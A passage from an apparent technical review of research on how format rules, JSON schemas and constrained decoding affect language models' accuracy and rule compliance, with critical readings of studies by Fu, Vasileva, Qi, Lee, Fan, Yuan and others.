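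Harder problems lowered compliance sharply in many models. Qwen3-32B followed all the rules on 73% of the primary-school problems but on only 18% of those from the AIME, a hard competition for school students. However, in the four models for which Fu and colleagues broke the results down, adding rules removed a larger share of correct answers on the primary-school problems than on the AIME. This comes close to what the hypothesis predicts, because harder problems reduced compliance without increasing the share of correct answers lost when rules were added.

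Two things weaken this evidence. Generation stopped at 16,384 tokens, and a response cut off there would fail any rule about its ending. Some models also showed no such decline. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, followed all the rules on 16% of the easy problems and 18% of the hard ones.

Fu and colleagues also argue that models sacrifice one demand to meet the other. In four of the weaker models, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant. But when a model's rates of correctness and compliance are both below one half, this happens even if the two are independent, with no trade-off between them. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the problems and kept all the rules in 28% of responses. Under independence, 9% of its responses would be correct and compliant, 23% only correct and 19% only compliant.

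The experiments that change the length of the reasoning are better evidence, since length and difficulty are otherwise correlated. In one, the researchers added the word "Wait" each time a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was about to stop reasoning. The more often they added it, the fewer rules the model followed. In another, they continued training the same model by reinforcement learning and gave no reward to responses above a maximum length.

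| Maximum length in training | All rules kept | Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The direction fits, but the effect on the rules is small. Between the shortest and longest limits, rule compliance changed by 20 responses out of 420, while accuracy changed by 11 points.

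A third experiment compares ways of teaching a model to reason. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but compliance, the share of responses that followed every rule, fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Reinforcement learning alone, with a reward for correct answers, raised accuracy to 28.4% and lowered compliance to 10.5%. Adding a small reward for marking off the reasoning kept compliance at 14.5% but reduced the gain in accuracy. Three other base models lost only about two points of compliance, but they had started at 10% or less.

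Released models show larger losses. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 90% on IFEval, and a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 scores 79%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scores 81%, and s1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, scores 58%. Training for correct answers can evidently weaken a model's previously learned tendency to follow format rules, as one would expect if the new training gave little or no reward for format.

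Fu and colleagues also tried a reminder, which they placed at the end of the model's reasoning. Qwen3-32B followed all the rules in 59% of responses instead of 44%, but its accuracy fell from 70% to 64%. The small DeepSeek model gained 4.5 points of compliance and lost 9.3 points of accuracy. The researchers inserted the word "Wait" before the repeated rule, which also made the model reason for longer, and they report no test of "Wait" on its own. Even so, a developer who repeats a format rule should check whether the answers are still right.

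### More rules at once

Real formats usually involve many requirements. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts under one to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. A program rejected combinations that contradict each other, such as a required word that contains a forbidden letter. Averaged over all models, the share of individual rules kept follows a simple curve, where k is the number of rules in the prompt:

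```
share of rules kept ≈ 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)
```

Vasileva fitted the curve to prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the results for prompts with nine to twelve to within 0.2 points on average. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of responses. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed all the rules in at least half of its responses when given up to six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer.

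The steep fall can happen without conflict between rules, because multiplying several moderate probabilities gives a small one. Vasileva tested for conflict with the *phi coefficient*, a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. The coefficient averaged 0.067 over 601 pairs of rules. The strongest correlations were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences fails both a rule about the sentence count and a rule that the first letters of its sentences spell a given word.

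Failures on different rules are nearly independent when taken in pairs, but less so across whole responses. If every rule were equally hard and failures were fully independent, each model's per-rule success rate at eight rules, raised to the eighth power and averaged over the models, would give 1.5% of responses with all eight rules kept. The observed rate is 5.7%, almost four times as high. As with errors in single tokens, failures that cluster in some responses leave more of the others fully valid. Weak correlations add up over the 28 pairs in a set of eight rules, and some sets are easier than others. Some models also left out the tags meant to mark their final answer, so the checker read their reasoning as part of the answer, which could break many rules at once.

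Part of the decline is also due to low output limits. Raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second.

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the text made no consistent difference. Having the model check and revise its own output raised the share of fully compliant responses by 0 to 11.5 percentage points. Allowing five attempts at each prompt, with credit if any succeeded, let models handle one or two more rules. This was about two-fifths of the gain expected from five independent attempts, because models tended to fail the same prompts again. If a harness retries without telling the model what went wrong, each retry should therefore help less than the first failure rate suggests.

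Compliance with rules about structure, such as exact counts of sentences or paragraphs, fell about twice as fast as compliance with rules about words. Vasileva also wrote 444 prompts whose rules could not all be met, to see which rule the models would break. When a prompt required a word but banned a letter in it, the models included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers with a given sum, they obeyed the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. So a concrete requirement sometimes overrides a prohibition.

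In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) objects to designs like these because rules that apply to the same text also make the task harder. The paper cites an earlier test in which two models kept lines of code to 79 characters 97% and 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% and 20% of the time when five other style rules were added. Some of that drop may come from the difficulty of writing code that satisfies all six rules, rather than from a limit on how many rules a model can follow.

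Kutomanov therefore uses rules that cannot get in each other's way. The model receives a meaningless stream of nouns and a list of replacements, such as "lake" by "stone", and has to rewrite the stream. Each occurrence of a listed word is either right or wrong. The statistical model behind the results describes the probability π that a replacement is right:

```
ln(π / (1 − π)) = sum of the effects of load + b
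```

The load effects come from the number of rules, the text's length, the word's position, and similar quantities. The term b is a random shift shared by all replacements in one request. It allows for some requests being harder throughout, so the method does not assume that failures within a response are independent. The *instruction capacity* is the number of rules at which the share of correct replacements falls to a chosen level, with every other load at its minimum.

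From 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini, a small, older model, can follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needs replacing. This does not necessarily contradict Vasileva's limit of a few rules, because the two use different standards. If 38 replacements each succeed 95% of the time independently, all of them succeed only 14% of the time. Kutomanov's rules are also much simpler. Because the replacements are the whole task, the experiment cannot show whether format or content suffers when they compete.

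### Rules that the model had already satisfied

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, asked the reverse question, whether rules damage the answer. They took mathematics, coding and question-answering problems that a model had solved without any rules. From each correct solution they extracted five rules that it already satisfied, such as using a certain method, staying near a certain length, or avoiding a certain word. They then gave the model the same problem with those rules attached, so it had already shown that it could solve the problem and meet the rules together.

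Models still failed many of the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust of the 21 models, again solved 91.4% on average: 96.7% in mathematics, 92.6% in code and 85.0% in question answering. GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% on average and only 50.8% in code, although it scored 91% on IFEval.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up the crabs that three people own, in a response with at least 18 sentences and clear headings. It worked out the three numbers correctly but wrote that 40 + 36 + 46 = 86, claimed to have verified the result, and put 86 after the required marker. The answer was valid but wrong, since the sum is 122. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was required to use the word "close" in a function or variable name. It added the word to the function name that the problem had specified, which broke another format rule. The tests could not find the function, although its logic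 was right.

These scores exaggerate the effect of the rules. The researchers kept only problems that the model had solved, so the score could only go down. Some of those successes were borderline, and any change to the prompt could have turned them into failures. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set under 90% of possible wordings. If a researcher keeps the problems it solved and rewords them, the model will fail about 10% of them even if the new wording adds no rules.

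Qi and colleagues ran a test that measures this, although they designed it to rule out an effect of prompt length. They paraphrased mathematics problems to make them as long as the versions with rules, without adding rules, and gave them to six models. The models solved 94.6% of the paraphrased problems on average, and 89.4% of the problems with rules. They therefore lost 5.4 points with paraphrasing alone, compared with 10.6 points with rules. The researchers call the loss from paraphrasing negligible, but it is about half of the loss with rules.

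The remaining five points or so are a reasonable estimate of how much the rules themselves lower these models' mathematics scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the six, but its loss of 3.3 points in mathematics is smaller than their average loss from paraphrasing, so the rules may not have caused it. The larger losses in code and question answering were not compared with losses from paraphrasing. The question answering results probably include many borderline successes, because even the best model solved only 45% of those questions to begin with.

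In one experiment, correctness did fall while the models still followed most of the rules. Eight models were asked to solve mathematics problems using between one and 16 required keywords taken from their own earlier solutions. They met over 94% of the keyword rules but solved only 84% of the problems. Even after allowing five percentage points for the effect of rewording, the share of problems they failed was larger than the share of keywords they missed. Putting the rules before the problem, or telling the model to prioritize a correct solution, made little difference.

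To look for a mechanism, Qi and colleagues measured *attention*, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one. At every step, they found the smallest set of tokens that received half the attention, then compared the share of rule tokens in that set with the share in the whole text. In seven models, the rules received more attention in failed solutions than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

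This could mean that attending to the rules harms the model's reasoning. It could also mean that the model attends more to the rules because they are hard to meet on that problem, or because its solution has already gone wrong. Only an experiment that changes the attention could distinguish these explanations. Mittal suggests the opposite mechanism for lost format, as do Fu and colleagues, in which the rules have too little influence by the end of a long response. Both mechanisms could be right, since one concerns wrong answers and the other broken rules, but neither Mittal nor Fu and colleagues measured attention.

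### Which demand gives way

The results differ mainly by model. Fu and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the same problems with and without rules, which avoids selecting earlier successes.

| Model | All rules kept | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
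| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% | 52.9% | 31.7% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, is the clearest case of a model that loses format but keeps content. Qi and colleagues also found this pattern. When they added rules, the model again solved 95.8% of its mathematics problems, a higher share than two other models built on Qwen2.5-32B, but it scored only 53% on IFEval. Adding rules has little effect on the accuracy of a model that mostly disregards them. The Qwen3 models followed more of the rules and lost a few points of accuracy. The DeepSeek models, which were trained on written-out reasoning, broke at least one rule in most of their responses and also lost many correct answers.

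The hypothesis that models in general give up the format first therefore does not hold. It fits some reasoning models on hard mathematics and DeepSeek-V3.1 in Mittal's experiment, but not o4-mini or Llama-3.3-70B in that same experiment, or the models that included their keywords and got the sum wrong. What a model gives up seems to depend a good deal on its training. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in all five studies, so the sizes of these losses may be out of date.

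Models easily break rules that require a particular ending, an exact count or a layout for the whole response, but they usually follow rules that require or forbid a word. Rules that require JSON fall in between. In Vasileva's tests, models that had to describe a scene as a JSON object succeeded 93% of the time when this was the only rule, and 68% on average across all the numbers of rules tested. For an exact number of paragraphs, the figures were 100% and 40%. Llama's 50-point loss on JSON in Mittal's experiment came from prompts that required a JSON response and then something else. Function calls rarely have this problem, because the harness is built to receive only the arguments and the schema has a place for each.

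## Experiments that add a format and measure whether the answer survives

The opposite experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only the format of the answer. A model solves the same problems in prose and in a format such as JSON, and the difference in accuracy is the format tax. Published estimates range from more than 60 percentage points to slightly below zero. Much of that spread comes from how researchers worded their prompts, how long they let outputs run, and how they scored answers that did not parse.

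### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate by reporting that models reason worse in a required format and that stricter formats generally worsen reasoning more. The study tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Each model answered in prose, in a format described in the prompt (JSON, XML or the indentation-based YAML), or in JSON mode. On classification tasks, such as choosing a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat prose.

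Part of the loss in reasoning came from the order of the fields. One task, Last Letter, asks the model to join the last letters of several words. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every response to this task, so the reasoning came too late to affect the answer.

Some of the other losses may not reflect worse reasoning. The table shows results for prompts that specified a JSON schema on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

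| Model | Accuracy in prose | Accuracy in JSON | JSON outputs that failed to parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku lost 63 points, but 60% of its outputs failed to parse. It scored 87% when the prompt asked for JSON without a schema, so most of its loss probably came from formatting errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points although nearly all its outputs parsed, so its answers got worse. Tam and colleagues concluded that parse failures were not the main cause of the losses, which holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo but is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku.

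In November 2024, .txt, the company that makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt first objected to the prompts. The prose prompt for Llama-3-8B specified how to lay out the answer, but the JSON-mode prompt only told the model that it must use "the tool", without describing a tool, giving a schema or mentioning JSON.

The second objection concerned how Tam and colleagues scored the responses. They had used another model, Claude 3 Haiku, to find the final answer in each one. Kurt rescored one set of recorded prose responses in several ways. A strict text pattern matched a correct answer in 35% of them, Claude found one in 57%, and looser patterns that accept answers such as "e-S-S-E" matched one in 61%. A program that needs the exact format would have accepted only the 35%, because the other correct answers did not follow that format.

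Kurt then reran the tasks on Llama-3-8B, with a prompt that showed the schema and a worked example. On Last Letter, the model scored 73% with this prompt alone and 77% when Outlines also enforced the schema. Scores on the other two reasoning tasks rose by one and three points. Kurt concluded that structure improves performance, but the gain on Last Letter is about six questions out of 150, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. More importantly, the 73% came from a prompt that already asked for JSON, so the comparison suggests that enforcement did no harm but does not measure how asking for JSON affects accuracy.

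Later tests that year also had mixed results. When Tam and colleagues enforced a schema on GPT-4o-mini, its score fell by 2.9 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on a puzzle about swapped objects, but rose by 3.0 on Last Letter. Rewording the prompt changed most of these scores by more than enforcing the schema did. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, an independent test from December 2024, found that structured output lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance on some tasks and had a less clear effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

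### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues published much larger experiments in April 2026. They tested six open-weight and four closed models on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and 500 writing tasks. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for documents. In the mathematics formats that the paper prints, a reasoning field comes before the answer, so the models had room to work out the problem. Neither a bad field order nor a short output limit built into the grammar can explain the losses.

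For the open-weight models, there were 144 comparisons with prose on the three reasoning tasks, one for each combination of model, task, format and enforcement (on or off). Lee and colleagues used *McNemar's test*, which counts only the questions that a model got right in one format and wrong in the other. If the format makes no difference, answers should change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right.

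Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of the 144 comparisons and rose significantly in 4. Chance would produce about seven significant results, roughly half of them gains. Most of the losses were in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic (26 of 48), and only 6 were in science. But the science test has fewer questions, so a loss there must be larger to reach significance. Without enforcement, Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points in science and 5.4 in mathematics.

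Averaged over tasks and formats, the six models' losses ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 points without enforcement and from 2.3 to 8.7 points with it. These losses are far smaller than the worst ones from 2024.

Writing quality also fell when a format was required. Qwen3-8B's texts, graded by GPT-5.2, scored 13.7 points lower when it had to write in LaTeX. The markup itself might have lowered the grades, so Lee and colleagues also removed it and graded the remaining prose, which still scored 10.1 points lower.

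Among the closed models, GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on the reasoning tasks when a format was requested but not enforced, while the newer GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained between 1.2 and 2.5 points. Some of these gains seem genuine. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano scored 7 to 14 points higher when asked for a format. Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles that it solved only when asked for a format and found that most of its prose answers contained real reasoning errors. The template may have led it to work through the constraints more reliably.

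Olmo-3.1-32B also gained on these puzzles, but because the format discouraged guessing. The model guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its prose responses, and the format's required reasoning field made this less likely. A free-form baseline therefore doesn't always reflect a model's best performance, and a weak baseline makes the format tax look smaller.

### Correct answers inside invalid outputs

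Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the output was invalid. Subtracting the share of valid outputs from the share of correct answers therefore gives a minimum for how often models were correct but invalid, whenever the difference is positive. For example, if 60% of outputs contain the right answer and 40% are valid, at least 20% must be correct but invalid, because at most 40% can be both correct and valid.

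| Model | Valid, not enforced | Right, not enforced | Least possible share right but invalid | Valid, enforced | Right, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76.4% | 61.3% | 0% | 98.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 55.9% | 0% | 95.6% | 53.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 64.6% | 71.8% | 7.2% | 90.5% | 70.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 39.3% | 64.2% | 24.9% | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.1% | 39.5% | 3.4% | 86.1% | 38.1% |
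| Nemotron-3-Nano | 40.1% | 51.3% | 11.2% | 91.0% | 51.9% |

At least a quarter of Olmo-3-7B's outputs were correct but invalid, and the true share is probably well above this minimum. If validity and correctness were independent, about 25% of outputs across the six models would be correct but invalid.

Enforcement raised average validity from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of right answers fell only from 57.3% to 55.7%. Validity presumably stayed below 100% because some outputs reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. Again assuming that validity and correctness are independent, the share of valid but wrong outputs would have risen from about 24% to 41%.

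Enforcement can still be worthwhile for a developer whose program rejects invalid outputs. With enforcement, 61.0% of Olmo-3-7B's outputs were right and 8.8% were invalid, so at least 52.2% were both valid and right. Without it, at most 39.3% were both. Such a program would therefore get more right answers with enforcement, even though the lenient score was 3.2 points lower.

Lenient scoring is hard to do fairly. Lee and colleagues first scored the mathematics problems with a program that extracted and compared the answers. It rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the reference was "3,5,7", and it made such mistakes more often on structured outputs. Replacing it with a language model that judged whether two answers were equivalent reduced the average tax in mathematics from 10.1 points to 6.6, so the scoring program had caused about a third of the apparent loss.

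The usual alternatives, leaving out questions with invalid outputs or counting those outputs as wrong, are worse. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, scored several small models on arithmetic both ways. With the invalid outputs left out, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 91.9% in prose to 88.9% in JSON, which was not a significant drop. With them counted as wrong, it fell from 87.9% to 71.1%. The first method favours easy questions, since the model's prose accuracy was four points higher on the questions it kept than on the full set. The second, like the scoring by Singh and colleagues, gives no credit for correct answers in invalid outputs.

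### The prompt and the decoder

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by giving the open-weight models the same prompt, which included the grammar and two examples, with enforcement on and off. They tested 72 combinations of model, task and format. The request, the enforcement or both had a significant effect in 39 of them. The effect was already present with the request alone in 36 of these and appeared only with enforcement in the other 3.

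These counts understate the importance of enforcement, because a moderate additional loss is often not statistically significant. Enforcement added 1.6 points to the average loss, almost 30% of the total. The extra loss was larger for JSON in mathematics. Averaged over the prompts, enforcement increased the loss there from 6.8 to 12.7 points for Qwen3-32B, from 9.1 to 15.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 11.9 to 22.8 for SmolLM3-3B. It made almost no difference for Olmo-3.1-32B and Nemotron-3-Nano. A developer who uses a small open-weight model for calculations in JSON should therefore test enforcement separately.

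Lee and colleagues suggest that asking for a format, even without enforcing it, lowers accuracy by changing how much the model writes. In about 110,000 pairs of responses, 71% of the structured outputs were shorter than the prose answer to the same question, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. The pattern was the same with and without enforcement. This fits the view that a format leaves less room for the model to work through the problem, although difficult questions may also make both lengths and answers unstable.

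Without enforcement, 24.1% of the answers that were right in prose became wrong in a format. That is about 15% of all questions, but accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so most of these losses must have been offset by the roughly 11% of questions whose answers changed from wrong to right. Lee and colleagues took one random sample per question, so they cannot tell how often two prose answers to the same question would also have disagreed.

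Most of the loss remained when the prompt explained the format with a grammar or examples, but letting the models reason freely before they formatted the answer recovered most of it.

### Longer schemas

In *Capacity, Not Format* (June 2026), Fan argues that how much a format requirement harms a model's answers depends on the model's spare capacity, meaning the ability left over after handling the task itself. A model that can solve the problems easily can also follow the format, while a model near its limit can't fully do both.

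The main experiment used 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Fan compared a short instruction to think step by step with a 1,774-character prompt that required a detailed JSON object. Because longer instructions might hurt performance by themselves, Fan added a 1,280-character prompt that required almost the same information in prose, such as known values, possible pitfalls and a check of the result.

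| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points and GPT-4o-mini's by about 9. Switching from prose to JSON lowered them by another 28 and 19. This control improves on the 2024 comparisons. It keeps the requested content the same but not the response length, which mattered a great deal for Haiku.

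Fan also varied the size of the schema.

| Requested output | Prompt length | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prose | 82 characters | 92.3% | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| Answer only | 73 | 91.7% | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| Reasoning, answer | 117 | 95.7% | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Approach, steps, answer | 177 | 93.7% | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
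| Full schema | 1,774 | 93.0% | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

None of the four models lost more than a point when the schema had just a reasoning field and an answer field. The large losses came with the full schema, which requires seven pieces of information about every step of the solution, as well as a restatement of the problem, an alternative method and much else. Braces and quotation marks are a small part of what it requires. Fan acknowledges that the schemas differ in length, nesting and number of fields, so the experiment can't show which of these causes the losses.

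The answer-only schema left GPT-4o no place to write out its steps, and its accuracy fell to 17%. The two Claude models scored about 90% with the same prompt. They may have solved the problems without written steps, or they may have written the steps anyway and broken the format. Fan's scoring would still have counted a correct answer in that case, since it takes the last number in a response when it can't parse the JSON.

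A test of OpenAI's JSON mode also suggests that the schema lowers accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in prose, 51% in JSON mode without a schema, and 34% with the full schema in the prompt. The difference between the first two scores was not significant. Fan did not test decoders that enforce a schema token by token, so these results provide little evidence about strict mode.

The evidence that Sonnet is immune is weaker than it looks in the tables. When Fan repeated the full-schema test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores with the short prompt and the smaller schemas containing reasoning stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to an unannounced change on the provider's servers and keeps the original result. But if the provider did change the system, the changed system would have a large format tax, since only its full-schema score fell substantially.

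### Why the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 conflict

Lee and colleagues found that asking Claude Haiku 4.5 for JSON did not lower its accuracy, while Fan found a drop of 36 points. Both tested the model on problems from MATH and asked for JSON without enforcing it.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 from MATH | 100 from its hardest level |
| Accuracy in prose | 91.8% | 88.7% |
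| Schema | Reasoning, then answer | Full schema, 1,774 characters |
| Output limit | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Change with JSON | +1.1 points | −36.2 points |

Problem difficulty explains little of the conflict between the two studies, because Haiku's accuracy in prose differed by only three points between the two problem sets. Schema length matters much more. With a schema like the one Lee and colleagues used, Haiku gained about 4 points on Fan's harder problems, so the studies agree when the schemas are similar.

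The full schema lowered accuracy mostly by making the responses too long. Haiku reached the 2,048-token limit in 49 of 100 responses, and 45 of those were wrong. On 77 problems that both models solved in prose, Sonnet's median response was 94 tokens long, compared with 665 for Haiku. Fan then raised the limit without changing the prompt.

| Output limit | Haiku's accuracy with the full schema | Responses that reached the limit |
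|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 52.5% | 49% |
| 4,096 tokens | 81.7% | 9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 84.0% | 2% |

The higher limit removed 31.5 points of the 36.2-point gap. The remaining 4.7 points may not come from JSON either, because Haiku scored only 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt. Fan did not report prose results at the higher limit, so JSON itself may still lower the score slightly.

This also changes what kind of failure Haiku's result is. Fan reports no parse failures among "successfully generated responses" and attributes the losses to reasoning. But a JSON object cut off at the token limit has no closing brace and cannot be parsed, so the scoring program presumably took the last number in the unfinished text. A harness could easily detect such an output and retry the request with a higher limit.

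GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Its loss of accuracy is the best evidence in Fan's paper that a demanding format can damage the reasoning itself.

### How well spare capacity predicts the tax

To test the explanation more generally, Fan measured how much accuracy four models lost on four hard benchmarks when they answered in JSON. Fan then compared each loss with the model's capacity, measured as its average accuracy in prose on the other benchmarks. Models with higher capacity tended to lose less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.50 over the 16 model-benchmark pairs (p = 0.047), but there were many exceptions.

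One exception is a task in which seven people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of these problems in prose, so they were not near the limit of its ability, yet its accuracy fell 24 points in JSON. Yuan and colleagues had found a similar drop in 2025, when GPT-4.1 solved 98.5% of such problems in prose and 85.9% in JSON, with a schema of only two fields. These tasks may be vulnerable because a model that shortens its working can skip a swap, and one skipped swap usually makes the answer wrong. Yuan and colleagues scored only the final answers, so they did not test this explanation.

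Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in these experiments, solved 96.2% of 133 problems from the AIME competition in prose and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in prose and three only in JSON, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.09). On GPQA Diamond, it lost 4.0 points in JSON (p = 0.17). Fan pooled the two results after seeing them and obtained p = 0.024, but adding a third benchmark raised the p-value to 0.17.

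That third benchmark was a set of 500 mathematics problems from the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. Opus solved 28.8% in prose and lost only 0.2 points in JSON. Fan argues that a format can do little harm when a model already fails most of the problems. But Opus solved 144 of them, so its accuracy could still have fallen substantially. It also seems odd that Opus would run out of spare capacity on a benchmark where it scores 96% but not on one where it scores 29%. The Opus results are a reason to test strong models on hard tasks, but they don't establish that the format tax affects such models. Providers have since released stronger models, which these experiments did not test.

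### A causal analysis that found almost no effect

The main experiment by Yuan and colleagues, first published in September 2025 and revised that December, supports the opposite view. They asked GPT-4o to answer questions from eight reasoning datasets in prose, JSON, XML or YAML, and varied the role that the prompt assigned to it, for example from mathematics teacher to chef or detective. Then they tested whether the format, the role or both affected accuracy. They call this causal inference because they set the format and the role themselves instead of observing users' choices. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

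The 48 scenarios are 24 pairs of a dataset and a format, each judged at two significance thresholds. The format had a significant effect in 2 pairs at the 0.05 threshold and in 3 at 0.1. If format never mattered, chance would produce about 1.2 and 2.4 such results. One of the three effects was a gain, with YAML raising accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%.

For GPT-4o, the experiment gives no good evidence of a format tax, though it can't rule one out. Some datasets were small, and on one with 40 questions about computer networks, a change from 25% to 33% was not statistically significant. Others were too easy or too hard to reveal much. GPT-4o scored above 94% in prose on two datasets, and it did no better than chance on a set of yes-or-no questions about credit decisions. But on the seven larger datasets, JSON changed its accuracy by at most 2.7 points in either direction, so a large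 loss is unlikely. Fan's results for GPT-4o with a short schema agree with this.

The finding does not hold for every model. GPT-4.1 did worse on swapped objects, and Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic score fell from 84% to 60% in JSON, even when Yuan and colleagues counted only valid outputs. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 showed no significant loss on any of the three datasets they tested it on.

### Self-criticism forced into a schema

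A format can also affect an intermediate step of a task. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) examined what happens when a model's critique of its own mistakes has to follow a schema. Qwen3-8B answered questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. When an answer was wrong, the model wrote a critique and tried again, with a maximum of five attempts.

In one version, the critique was free text. In the other, the Outlines library forced it into a JSON object with an error type and a correction rule. The model had to choose one of five error types: looking in the wrong passage, missing the link between two facts, inventing a fact, making a faulty inference, or using the wrong format.

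The model eventually answered 50 of 100 questions correctly with free-text critiques, and 38 when the critiques had to follow the schema. With the schema, it missed 23 questions that it had answered correctly with free text, and correctly answered 11 that it had missed (p = 0.059). It classified the error as "wrong format" in 96 of the 100 first critiques, and in 58 cases it repeated the same formatting error until its attempts ran out. Zhou calls this *structure snowballing*. Every critique satisfies the schema, but the model keeps correcting the format of its answer and never looks for a mistake in its reasoning.

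Some of these diagnoses were right, however, because the scoring required an exact match. One question asked over how many centuries people had built a certain dwelling. The model answered "Three", which the scoring program rejected because the reference answer was "three centuries". In the free-text version, the model wrote that its answer was correct apart from the wording, and then repeated it. In the schema version, it wrote an instruction to answer "Three centuries", and the program accepted that answer.

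The 12-point difference is also hard to interpret because the selection of questions largely fixed the free-text score in advance. Zhou chose 55 of them because the free-text version had solved them on a later attempt, and 45 because it had failed. The experiment also had no version that offered the five error types without enforcing them, so it cannot separate the effect of the categories from that of the masking. Finally, the schema puts the error type before the correction rule, so the model must name its mistake before writing anything about it. Putting a free-text explanation first would be a simple way to test whether the field order caused the repeated diagnosis.

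## Controlled tests of function calls

In most of the experiments described so far, the content was a single answer, such as a number, which a scoring program could often find even in an invalid response. With function calls, the model has to decide whether to call a function, choose the right one, and get every argument right. Researchers also have to decide when two calls count as the same, and that decision affects how much a format seems to reduce accuracy.

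### Ways to score a function call

The method that takes the fewest resources compares the model's call with a reference call. A program parses the call into an *abstract syntax tree* (AST), a structure that separates the function's name from its arguments, and then checks each part. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) chose this method partly because it scales easily to thousands of functions. It doesn't need a working version of any of them.

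The comparison can be too strict, for instance if it rejects "NYC" because the reference value is "New York City". It can also be too lenient. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) removes punctuation from all values before comparing them. If that includes decimal points, a refund of $1,850 would match one of $18.50.

Researchers can instead run the call and compare its result with the expected one. Different calls that produce the same result then all count as correct, but this method requires working functions.

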